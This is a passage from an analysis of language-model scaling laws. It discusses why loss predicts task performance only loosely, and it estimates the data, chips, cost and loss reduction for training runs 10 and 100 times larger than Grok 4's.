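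Models with the same loss did about equally well on other tasks, whatever their context length, but a longer context could still help by lowering the loss. The experiments covered only contexts of 1,024, 2,048 and 3,076 tokens, and the test questions were short. A model trained to use 100,000 tokens might well do better on long documents than its loss on short passages would suggest.

Smooth curves for the loss on correct answers are consistent with the finding by Lourie's team that most tasks are hard to predict, because the team measured scores, and a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. A model can give the right answer a higher probability than before and still choose a wrong one, if the wrong answer's probability has also risen. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the loss curve held even on a science test where Mamba never did better than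 guessing.

A developer can expect a larger training run to lower the loss on many kinds of text at once, but can predict much less reliably which new tasks the model will be able to do. That depends more on the training data than on the model's design. Filling a shortage of prose with code or generated mathematics therefore changes how useful each further fall in loss is.

### Runs 10 and 100 times larger

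The table lists the requirements, assuming 20 tokens per parameter, 100 trillion usable tokens (a fifth of the indexed web), H100s running at full speed for three months, and 2024 rental prices. The reducible loss is calculated using the corrected Chinchilla law.

| | Grok 4's compute | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^28 |
| Text | 41 trillion tokens | 130 trillion | 410 trillion |
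| Readings of the usable text | 0.4 | 1.3 | 4 |
| H100 chips | 64,000 | 640,000 | 6.4 million |
| Lowest rental cost | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Reducible loss (nats) | 0.047 | 0.031 | 0.021 |

At 10 times Grok 4's compute, a developer would train on the usable text little more than once. A smaller model trained on five times as many tokens per parameter would need about three passes, which would still barely raise the loss. The run would be a quarter of the size at which H100s begin to lose efficiency. For it to pay off, the model's buyers would have to value a 0.016-nat fall in loss, and whatever new abilities come with it, at more than the additional $4.5 billion cost.

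With 100 times Grok 4's training compute, the model would read the text four times, which Muennighoff's team found nearly harmless. If only a tenth of the web is usable, it would need to read the text eight times, and the developer would probably also want stronger weight decay or generated text. The run would be two and a half times past the point where H100s lose efficiency, so the developer would need larger batches or faster connections, or would have to accept some idle chips. It would cost another $45 billion and reduce the loss by about a further 0.010 nats. If the largest runs grew fourfold a year, developers would reach this size a little over three years after Grok 4.
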